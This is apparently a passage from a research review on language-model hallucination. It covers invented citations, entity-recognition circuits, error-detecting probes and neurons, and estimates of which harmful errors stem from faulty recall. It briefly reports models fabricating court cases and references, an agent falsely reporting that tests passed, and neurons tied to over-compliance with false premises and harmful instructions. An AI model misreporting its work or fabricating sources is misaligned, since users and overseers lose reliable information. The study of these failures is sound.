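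Naser's instructions also pushed the models to invent citations, because they told each model to cite only papers it was confident existed but to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five had to break one of these rules. In every model, requests for recent papers produced more errors than requests for foundational ones. With the higher threshold, the error rates across all models were 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones. Both are well above the 42% for the whole set, so the figures can't describe all the same references. The rate for the whole set may be lower because, in another part of the experiment, models chose papers from a list that Naser supplied.

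Naser also reports that none of 3,030 replies to "unprompted" questions contained a formal citation, and concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucinations. His evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the appendix shows that the instructions for these questions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The models followed that instruction, so the result doesn't show what they would do if nobody mentioned citations. The software also counted a citation only if it had at least two features, such as an author with a year, a journal name or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), so it could have missed a sentence that credited a finding to "Smith's 2019 study".

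### Famous papers are easier to cite

A model should cite a paper more accurately if the paper's details appeared often in the model's training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1, using a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper.

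Among GPT-4.1's references that matched a real paper, those to more-cited papers were closer to the true record, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. Accuracy began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and Niimi places near-perfect recall at about 1,250. Titles and first authors became reliable at much lower citation counts than journals and co-authors did. The accuracy of the publication year was almost unrelated to citation count.

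GPT-4.1 made errors even above the upper threshold. It gave the wrong year and journal for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. It also cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" with the author list from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. Those researchers never used that title. Niimi suggests that the model had merged several well-known papers with similar titles.

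The correlation also covers only real papers, because an invented paper has no citation count and Niimi had to leave out the 17 invented references. It shows that GPT-4.1 described famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, not that it invented fewer papers on famous subjects. Other evidence does suggest that models invent fewer references on well-known subjects. Naser's models had their lowest error rate on artificial intelligence, 26.6%, and their highest on structural engineering, 50.1%. He also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

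These results resemble Kalai and colleagues' prediction that models make more errors about birthdays that appear rarely in the training text. Missing knowledge therefore contributes to both wrong answers about people and fake references.

### Supplied names and generated names

An entity question gives the model a name and asks for a fact about it, while a request for sources usually describes a subject and requires the model to produce the names. The table illustrates the range with two questions from the circuit studies and two hypothetical legal requests.

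| Request | Name supplied | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | A person | A fact |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | A person | The title of another specific thing |
| Which later cases applied *Pilecki v Poland*? | A case | The name of another case |
| Find a case on when to prosecute a child | None | The name of a case |

In the first row, the model can react to the name "Michael Jordan" before it writes anything. In the last row, there is no case name to recognise until the model has written something like "R v J", and by then it has already presented the case as real. A signal that the name is unfamiliar would have to come while the model was choosing the name, or else make it retract what it had just written.

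The two forms also differ in how many right answers they have. A question about Jordan's sport has one, while many papers would satisfy a request for important work on earthquake engineering. That should make the second request easier, because the model can choose the papers it knows best, but it loses this advantage when someone demands eight papers or wants only recent ones. A lawyer's request can be harder still, because the lawyer may need a precedent for one particular argument, and none may exist. The model should then reply that there is nothing to cite, but it can't work this out by checking whether it recognises a name in the request.

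The Karpathy error falls between the two forms, because the question supplied his name but the answer had to be a paper's title. The title was real, so Zhao and colleagues' method would accept the reference if it appeared in a published paper. *R v J* is further from an entity question, because the case was invented and the prosecutor may not have supplied any name.

A famous author's name can also appear in a reference to an invented paper. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the author names in arXiv's invented references to real researchers. These names were 22.2% less likely to match anyone than names in genuine references, so some of them were probably invented too. But the researchers who did match had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. The models evidently tend to attach invented titles to prominent people, which makes the references look more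 credible to readers who recognise the name.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* first used ChatGPT for research, and it supplied cases that didn't exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. To get these copies, they presumably gave ChatGPT the names of the cases. That would make the second request much closer to an entity question than the first, because the prompt contained an unfamiliar name and the right reply was that ChatGPT could find no such case.

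## Does the entity mechanism operate outside entity questions?

An invented court case, an altered flight time and an unfounded "no signs of dehydration" could share a cause. One hypothesis is that a model runs a single general check, roughly for whether it has the relevant knowledge, before it states anything, and that this check can fail in any kind of task. The name-recognition signal in Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku would then be the best-studied part of that check. The rival hypothesis is that entity recognition is only one of several mechanisms that produce false statements.

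### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers can test these hypotheses with interventions like those in the circuit studies, and with probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity to estimate whether the output is wrong.

| Experiment | If there is one general check | If there are several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on invented names and try it on other errors | It works almost as well | It does much worse |
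| Adjust a feature found with entity questions | Error rates change in every kind of task | Error rates change mainly on entity questions |
| Look for features linked to each kind of error | The same features appear | Different features appear |

Probes provide weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than interventions do, because different causes can produce the same signal. A probe might detect a model's uncertainty about both a name and a sum, even if the two kinds of uncertainty arise in different ways.

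Most of the probe studies report AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### From invented names to mathematics

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that a probe transfers. The researchers asked models for detailed answers about general topics, famous people, research citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. These labels are noisy. When the researchers planted errors in 100 passages, the labeling process caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

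The main probes were for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the number gives the model's size in billions of parameters. The training set had about 25,000 labelled answers, including some short trivia answers. For each token, the simplest probe calculates

probability of invention = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's list of numbers near the end of the network, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The table compares this probe's AUC with that of the best of three simpler measures of uncertainty, such as how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model repeats it.

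| Test | 8B: probe | 8B: best simple measure | 70B: probe | 70B: best simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The probes weren't trained on mathematics or on medical questions from that test. The mathematics result is more surprising, because a wrong step in a calculation doesn't involve an unfamiliar name. In the 8B model, however, the probe did no better on mathematics than checking how much repeated answers varied. It may therefore have detected general uncertainty, which is consistent with both hypotheses. The probe's advantage over that check in the 70B model is harder to explain that way. Length could account for some of it, since each solution was given the score of its highest-scoring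 token. Longer solutions therefore tend to score higher, and models may write longer solutions to problems they get wrong.

The probes could also detect errors in text that a different model had written, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so they can't rely solely on a check that failed inside the model that made the error. They may instead respond to whether the model reading the text represents a statement as doubtful.

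Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. A detector built from short questions therefore can't be assumed to work as well on ordinary replies.

Obeso and colleagues didn't design their probes to detect conflicts with a supplied document or false relationships between real things. The probes could miss a correct case name attached to the wrong ruling, and the results provide no evidence about the dehydration error.

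### Errors in tool calls

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues looked for a general error signal in models as they call tools. They gave 750 tasks to each of 18 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and left the least accurate models out of the main analysis. A probe reading each model's activity on the last token of the call had an AUC above 0.80 in most models and layers.

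The researchers then trained probes on some types of error and tested them on others. For example, a probe might be trained on calls with a wrong value or a missing parameter, then tested on calls to invented tools. The AUC stayed above 0.75 for many models and was higher for the larger ones. This suggests that different tool errors leave a similar trace. It doesn't show that the trace comes from entity recognition, because the probes were trained on tool calls rather than entity questions.

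*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found a similar signal in calls to calculators and other simple tools. Its probes correctly classified about 73% to 86% of calls across three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Making the same request three times and checking whether the calls agreed was more accurate, at about 94% to 95%. But in the Qwen model, this method caught only about 45% of the hallucinated calls, compared with 74% for the probe.

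Neither study covers an agent's false report at the end of a task. Their probes predict whether a tool call is correct before the tool returns anything, while an agent that misreports a failed test has already received the result.

### Neurons that affect more than trivia

An intervention study offers stronger evidence of a shared cause. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. They studied six open models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.3 70B, and needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand to predict the errors. A classifier using these neurons also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, it was right 96.7% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, where a classifier using randomly chosen neurons did better.

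Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 while the models did other tasks. Increasing the activity generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want. If so, the shared cause is pressure to answer rather than a faulty check on knowledge.

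A fourth task, FaithEval, shows why this isn't a single cause of all hallucinations. The benchmark gives the model a passage containing false information and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. The researchers treated accepting the passage as over-compliance and measured it by the model's accuracy. Turning the neurons up therefore tended to improve the score on a test of faithfulness. Turning them down might reduce wrong answers from memory but make the model more likely to ignore a document it was supposed to follow.

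*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) later found that the neurons were less distinctive than they first appeared. The study repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Probes again predicted which answers were wrong, but separate searches on three sets of questions in Gemma found no neuron common to all three. General trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, while biomedical questions and general web queries shared none.

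This doesn't prove that the question sets have separate mechanisms. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 closely tracked others that the method had passed over, so it could have picked different neurons carrying the same signal each time. The intervention result is harder to reconcile with the original account. Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the neurons mainly caused wrong answers, one might expect accuracy to rise. More refusals could explain the fall, since Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as incorrect.

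### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Even on short questions, not every error comes from a missing fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors a model made despite having it. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on trivia and web-search questions. They classed a fact as missing if the model consistently failed to answer a direct question about it. If the model consistently succeeded, they tried other prompts with the same meaning and collected any wrong answers.

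To check this division, they steered the models' internal activity towards correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already contains the right one. It reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the fact, and by less than 8% when it didn't. This difference supports the division, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

A perfect "do I know this?" check would not prevent errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, because the check would correctly return yes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy is probably one of these, since the model later named a paper that he did co-write. Simhi and colleagues also found that models with the same knowledge made different errors of this kind, so a list of questions likely to trigger them in one model wouldn't necessarily suit another.

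Kim and colleagues, who want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, made a similar division using rephrased questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and SimpleQA. They treated knowledge as accessible if the model gave the right answer after any rephrasing, change of instructions or change in how it selected its words. The table shows how they classified the questions that models first got wrong, using about ten rephrasings of each.

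| Instructions | Wrong every time, without expressing doubt | Right at least once | Never right, but expressed doubt at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answer the question | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Some prompts also invite "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Inviting the model to admit ignorance moved most of the persistent errors into the last column but barely changed the middle column. This is consistent with a refusal mechanism that can prevent errors caused by missing knowledge but does little about failures to retrieve a fact the model has. But a question moved if the model expressed doubt even once, so the table doesn't show that the invitation would reliably prevent the error.

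The middle column probably includes some lucky guesses too. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten independent attempts would be right at least once 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that the median share of rephrasings with a correct answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so the models could answer many of these questions only occasionally.

Remedies also worked differently on the two groups of errors. Among the errors they flagged, seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of those that rephrasing could fix, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. These results all come from questions answered from memory, so they count against the single-check hypothesis even when no document is supplied.

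### Errors against memory and errors against a document

Some of the usual warning signs of hallucination disappear when a model answers from a document instead of from memory. Hajji and colleagues compared detection methods on six open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. They tested answers from memory with questions about Wikipedia facts and nonexistent things, and answers from a document with passages that were false, self-contradictory or missing the answer.

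Methods that ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree worked well for detecting errors when a model answered from memory, but generally failed when its answers contradicted a document it was given. This could be because the model ignores the document and repeats a fact it remembers well. Its answers then agree with each other, so it looks confident even though they all conflict with the document.

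Hajji and colleagues had more success with a method that measures how much attention the model pays to its input while writing. It updates a running confidence score at each token:

confidence = α × token's probability + (1 − α) × attention × previous confidence

Here α sets the weight of the current token's probability. In the version best suited for document errors, "attention" is the average attention to all the input tokens. A model that writes without attending to the passage therefore gets a lower score.

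The result shows that the two kinds of error have different symptoms, as they would if several mechanisms were involved. But a single faulty check could also produce different symptoms depending on whether a document was present, and the researchers didn't test causation by changing the models' attention to see whether the errors went away. The difference in symptoms matters to a developer choosing a detector whether there is one mechanism or several, though the short test passages are much simpler than a hospital record.

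### Features for particular errors

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind wrong answers in Gemma 2 9B. Half of the errors in their main data set involved numbers and half involved entities. They picked out four features that were active almost exclusively on wrong answers. Two appeared with wrong numbers, including one that appeared when the model gave the year as 1993. The other two appeared with swapped names, such as Edison for Tesla or Rowling for Tolkien.

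Chen and colleagues' method of selecting features favoured finding separate mechanisms, which weakens this evidence. They ranked features by how strongly each promoted the wrong word over the right one, so a feature that promotes "1993" will turn up with wrong dates whatever caused the mistake. They also didn't switch the features off to see whether the answers improved. The study offers some support for a shared signal too, because one probe using 100 features detected both kinds of error, with an AUC of 0.93 on the main data and 0.80 on trivia.

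There is better evidence that parts of factual recall are specific to entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that give a model access to facts about one famous person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, strongly suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama almost eliminated the model's recall of facts about him but hardly affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump. The effect was specific to the chosen entity for 131 of the 200 neurons they tested.

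They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing entity. The model then recovered the answer to 63.3% of the questions it had answered correctly with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron. The effects were weaker and less consistent in six other models. A fault in this kind of recall could explain why a model gets a fact about Obama wrong, but not why it miscopies a departure time from a list.

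### Is refusal the default in every model?

In the original circuit, the model declines by default unless a familiar name suppresses the refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that appears to answer by default instead. Given 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got 102 of them wrong.

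Kazei found several features linked to refusals, including one that was active in every refusal. Turning that feature up made the model start with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", on all 30 questions in one test. But only about a third of the full replies were refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to start with the same wording, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect. The feature seems to control how a reply begins more than whether the model has the fact.

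A search through all 32,768 features found no comparable marker for confident wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations. The features most closely linked to them reflected the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. This model may produce wrong answers simply because it attempts an answer when it lacks the fact, without having to suppress a refusal or start a special "hallucination" process. But the search could have missed a marker, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

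The obscure questions don't test name recognition well. One asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, and even a model with the Haiku circuit might answer it because the awards are so familiar. PopQA, which asks about named entities, is a better comparison. Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of PopQA questions, while Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9%. Llama also declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, which looks much more like refusal by default.

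Kazei suggests that the default depends on a model's training after pretraining. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models differ in many other ways. If it is right, the circuit in Haiku is one way that training can organise refusal, and other language models need not have it.

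The same may be true of a general signal for correctness. Kazei trained probes on one set of questions to predict whether a model's answers were right, then tested them on two other sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common outcome. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, they lost all of it on average. So a signal that works across different sets of questions exists in some models but is weak or absent in others, even when the task stays the same.

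Kazei also compared each probe with classifiers that saw only the question. On the 784 questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of these classifiers by only 2.4 percentage points. Much of its success in predicting whether the model would answer correctly came from identifying hard questions. Probes in other studies could benefit from the same shortcut, so a high AUC alone doesn't show that a network checks what information it has stored.

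### From open models to deployed systems

All these experiments used models that anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters. Such experiments require access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for commercial models. Deployed systems may also search the web, reason at length before replying and carry out long tasks, and any of these could change where an error starts.

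The probes built by Obeso and colleagues and by Yeats and colleagues generally worked better in larger models. But Gao and colleagues found that adjusting the neurons they identified had less effect on the three larger models than on the three smaller ones. Errors might therefore become easier to detect but harder to control as models grow, though the models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems.

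A model's training may matter more than its size. On PopQA, the correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. A finding from one developer's model may therefore not hold for another developer's model of similar size.

Even a probe that transfers well may not be accurate enough to use. The strongest probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of invented items in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. If 50 of every 1,000 names, dates and citations were invented, it would correctly flag 36 and falsely flag 95. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score rose too high. On SimpleQA, a cutoff strict enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also prevented about half of the correct answers.

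## What share of harmful fabrication resembles an entity question?

If hallucinations have several causes, the practical importance of the entity studies depends on how many harmful errors resemble the questions those studies used. No published study appears to have measured that share. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It reports that most of the errors found in answers drawn from documents did not involve invented names or numbers, but it covers only 40 replies, all on one subject. Other researchers have sorted hallucinations into types, but these don't match the four conditions from the circuit studies. The ranges below are therefore this reference's own calculations from published counts.

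### A strict count and a broad count

The strict count includes an error only if the request named an entity, the model had to answer from memory, a word or short phrase was enough to answer it, and declining was acceptable. The broad count includes all of these errors, plus any others in which the model supplied a specific fact or name from memory, whatever the format.

The strict count covers the setting where researchers have traced the mechanism. The broad count covers errors that could also involve a failure of recall. Neither count identifies the cause of an error. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy belongs in the strict count, even though the model could name one of his real papers a moment later.

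| Setting and error | Strict? | Broad? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: wrong birthday for a named person | Yes | Yes | The question meets all four conditions |
| Conversation: wrong date in a long biography | No | Yes | The model recalls the date, but could have left it out |
| Conversation: wrong answer about the energy of a falling object | No | No | The model misapplies a formula that it states correctly |
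| Document: "no signs of dehydration" | No | No | The claim is about a note that the model can read |
| Document: misread medical abbreviation | No | Yes | The note supplies the abbreviation and memory supplies the meaning |
| Coding: invented package | No | Yes | The user describes a job and the model supplies the name |
| Coding: wrong path to a file | No | Usually not | The project contains the answer, though a model may half-remember a famous project |
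| Agent: altered departure time | No | No | The model only has to copy the time |
| Agent: false report that tests passed | No | No | The test results contradict the report |
| Court: invented precedent | Usually not | Yes | Lawyers normally ask for a case on some point of law, without naming one |
| Court: real case misdescribed | Usually not | Depends | It is a recall error only if the model didn't have the judgment to read |
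| Journal: invented reference | Usually not | Yes | Most requests give a subject, though some name an author |

The two counts differ most for invented precedents, references and packages. These are among the best-known fabrications, and the strict count excludes almost all of them because the model produces the name itself.

### Bounds for ordinary conversation

The best starting point is Ren and colleagues' labelled conversations from 2023, in which 157 of the 251 replies that contained a hallucination (62.5%) conflicted with facts. If faulty recall caused all 157 and none of the other 94, the broad share would be 62.5%. This is roughly an upper limit, but the true share could be higher because each reply received only one label, and a reply that mainly ignored the user's input could also have contained a misremembered fact.

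The true share must be lower, since the 157 include errors like the one about the falling object. The topic data gives some idea of how much lower. Ren and colleagues list a hallucination rate for each of 24 topics, but not the number of conversations in each or the types of error. Suppose that all the topics were the same size and had the same mix of error types. "Math & Number Problems" and "Dates, Time & Calendar Info", with rates of 60% each, would then account for about 20% of all the errors. Ren and colleagues link the high rates in these topics to weak numerical and temporal reasoning. Leaving them out reduces the broad share to

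62.5% × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 50%

Three other topics seem to depend more on reasoning or language skills than on recalled facts: grammar correction, translation, and "Nature & Simple Concepts", whose typical words include "riddle", "apples" and "left". If these are excluded too, the five excluded topics account for about 39% of errors, and the broad share falls to about 38%.

The range from 38% to 50% is a rough estimate, and the true share could fall outside it. If the topics were equal in size, the overall hallucination rate would be about 25%. The actual rate was 31.4%, so larger topics must have tended to have higher rates. Surely some errors in the excluded topics were failures of recall, and some in the remaining topics were failures of reasoning.

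The same method gives a rough figure for the strict count. Four topics seem especially likely to contain questions about named things: AI models, chatbots and online AI tools, AI assistants, and geography and world affairs. Together they would account for about 25% of errors, or 16% after multiplying by the 62.5% that conflicted with facts. Many of those errors would not qualify, because people often ask how a named product works or how two products differ, and those questions take more than a short phrase to answer. Questions about named drugs or companies in the other topics would raise the figure. The strict share is probably well below a fifth, but the published tables don't rule out a higher one.

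Ren and colleagues probably raised the broad share by filtering out code and long messages, and lowered the strict share by filtering out conversations with redacted names. The shares also depend on the choice of models. Almost half the conversations used Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023 that had to rely on its memory. Current products can often search for a fact instead, which should reduce recall errors but gives the model more text to misread.

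A second data set gives a similar upper limit. *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels the erroneous passages in Arabic answers by one model, Fanar-1-9B. Factual contradictions (wrong facts) make up 58.9% of these passages, more than five times the 11.1% that are factual fabrications (invented facts). Together they account for 70%, and inconsistencies with the context account for another 27.4%. Ren and colleagues didn't separate wrong facts from invented ones, so their 62.5% describes hallucinations in general, and the share among fabrications alone could be quite different.

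### Bounds for documents, code and citations

When the answer is in a supplied document, the strict count is zero by definition. The broad count can still include errors where the model adds something from memory, and how often it does so depends heavily on the documents.

Hagar and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a journalist's task in mid-2025. They supplied up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked five questions that ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Twelve of the 40 replies contained hallucinations. The researchers rated five hallucinations "alarming". Those five were 14% of all the hallucinations, which implies a total of about 36.

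Most of the 36 errors were overconfident interpretations. A model would describe an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the text indicated that, or present a senator's opinion as fact. Several replies contained fabricated quotations, but those belong in the broad count only if the words came from memory. The only clear candidate, about 3% of the total, is an acronym that a model expanded wrongly. A few others are uncertain. For example, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy. The cited document didn't mention this, and ChatGPT may have picked up the idea in training. One person labelled all the errors, so the figure can't be precise, but it suggests a very low broad share for this kind of work.

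The share is much higher in clinical notes. Of the 30 hallucinations that evaluators could classify in the African primary care study, 14 (47%) involved a misidentified drug or a misread abbreviation. In those cases, the note contained a term whose meaning the model had to supply from its training. Notes full of abbreviations probably lead to more of these errors than news articles and court filings.

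Shan and colleagues' categories allow a similar estimate for coding agents. Failed imports and nonexistent functions, the errors most likely to come from a false memory of a public package, made up 42% of the hallucinated tool calls. The other 58% were wrong paths, badly formatted requests and mistakes about open files. The true share is probably lower than 42%, because that figure includes failed imports of a project's own code, which the agent could have looked up. It could be higher if the agents were misremembering the file layout of well-known projects.

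The broad share is highest for citations. Invented cases make up ten of the 18 errors (56%) in Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, and the share would be 100% if ChatGPT also produced the other eight from memory. In Zhao and colleagues' audit of scientific papers, nearly every error counts toward the broad share, but only because the researchers looked for titles that don't exist.

### What people use the models for

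To combine these settings into one share, we need to know how often people use models for each. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, quote worldwide figures that OpenAI publishes for individual accounts. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, accounts for 28.8% of use and writing for 28.1%. Seeking information, the category where entity questions belong, accounts for slightly less than 20%. It also includes searches for recipes and products to buy, so entity questions must be a smaller share.

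The share of use is not the share of errors, because some requests produce more errors than others. Suppose, generously, that 20% of requests are entity questions and that the error rate is r on those and s on everything else. The strict share of errors is then

0.2r ÷ (0.2r + 0.8s)

If models err equally often on entity questions and other questions, the strict share is 20%. If they err three times as often on entity questions, it rises to 43%, and if they err a third as often, it falls to 8%. Entity questions would produce most of the errors only if models erred on them more than four times as often as on other questions. That is possible for questions as obscure as SimpleQA's, but ordinary users also ask about famous people, and the assistants in the BBC and EBU study did comparatively well when asked where Elon Musk is from.

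At work, the strict share should be smaller. Seeking information accounts for 11.4% of work-related use in the OpenAI figures that Ma and colleagues quote, compared with 39.6% for writing. Many writing requests also supply the text to work on, since the category includes editing, translation and summaries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, asking for information or clarification remains the largest category.

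These figures probably leave out a lot of the work in which memory matters least. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, excludes business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. Anthropic (2026) covers more of that work, classifying what people got from conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products. Written work such as reports and presentations made up about a third, conversational output such as explanations and advice another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. Explanations were the most common single output, at 17%, but an explanation is longer than the answer to an entity question. Anthropic's figures also exclude Claude Code, where people delegate more of the decisions.

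The mix also depends on whose conversations researchers collect. Ma and colleagues analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Requests to produce something or carry out a task made up 74.8% of them, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The topics also shifted over time, with writing reaching 53.7% of the conversations in November 2023 and chitchat, role play and personal reflection reaching 60.1% in June 2025. A share calculated from one collection may not apply to another, or to the same one a year later.

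### From the number of errors to the amount of harm

A simple way to include harm is to multiply three quantities for each type of error:

harm = number of errors × chance that nobody notices × cost if nobody notices

This leaves out the harm from errors that someone does notice, such as the time a judge spends on a fake case, but it shows why frequency alone can mislead.

Similar errors can do different amounts of harm, depending on what the reader will do with the information. In Reiter's example, if a summary of a medical consultation wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong treatment. If it wrongly records that the patient's wife was vomiting, the error probably won't affect the patient's care. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be the better choice if fewer of them do serious damage. Both errors in his example concern what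 someone said in a consultation, so neither belongs in the strict or the broad count.

Hagar and colleagues also rated half of the hallucinations they found as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and 14% as alarming, leaving about 36% as mild. So errors that invent no names or numbers can still be serious. Hagar and colleagues argue that misinterpretations are harder to spot than wrong names or dates because they sound plausible and fit what the reader expects.

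*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the best large study of errors that go unnoticed. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. The conversations were with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the failure rate is out of date. "Failure" also covers much more than hallucination, including replies that misunderstood what the user wanted.

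A user who doesn't complain may still have noticed the error. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they never wrote back after seeing the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that drew no visible reaction fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still labelled invisible. But no user saw the new replies, so none could complain, and the result is weak evidence about whether people notice newer models' errors.

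Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often have the expertise to recognise a mistake. Any collection of errors based on user complaints will therefore contain too many from fields where checking is easy.

Delegation also gives people fewer chances to notice an error. Anthropic found that a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of messages, while a typical Claude Code session that did the same contained a single human prompt. Someone who reads replies over 13 rounds has more chances to catch a false statement than someone who reads only the finished article.

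### Why public records favour invented citations

Court and journal records have the same bias, because a quick search can expose an invented source but not a misdescribed one. Suppose a set of court filings cites 100 invented cases and misdescribes 300 real ones. If opponents and judges catch 60% of the invented cases and 10% of the misdescribed ones, the public record will contain 60 invented cases and 30 misdescribed ones. Invented cases would then make up two-thirds of the record but only a quarter of the errors in the filings.

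This raises the broad share in public records, because an invented case almost always comes from memory, while a misdescribed case may come from misreading a judgment. The bias is even stronger in the audit of scientific papers, which counted only nonexistent titles. Neither record is evidence that most harmful errors in legal or scientific work are failures of recall.

Errors that someone catches may also do less harm than errors that go unnoticed. A court can disregard a fake precedent once it knows about it, but a slightly wrong description of a real precedent may influence a decision without anyone questioning it. Invented cases can still do harm even though they are easy to find, because they can get a lawyer fined and delay the client's case.

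### How far the weights move the answer

The next table shows how much the answer depends on judgements about harm. All its numbers are invented. Of 100 errors, 10 belong in the strict count and 40 in the broad count, in line with the rough estimates for conversation. Each calculation multiplies the number of errors by the chance that nobody notices and by the harm in arbitrary units. One column assumes that people delegate work and rarely check it, and the other that they check delegated work carefully but trust the facts a model recalls.

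| Error | Count it belongs in | Harm if people trust delegated work | Harm if people trust recalled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wrong answer about a named thing | Strict and broad | 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 | 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 10 |
| Wrong recalled fact in a longer answer | Broad | 25 × 0.4 × 1 = 10 | 25 × 0.8 × 3 = 60 |
| Invented case, reference or package | Broad | 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 0.8 × 10 = 40 |
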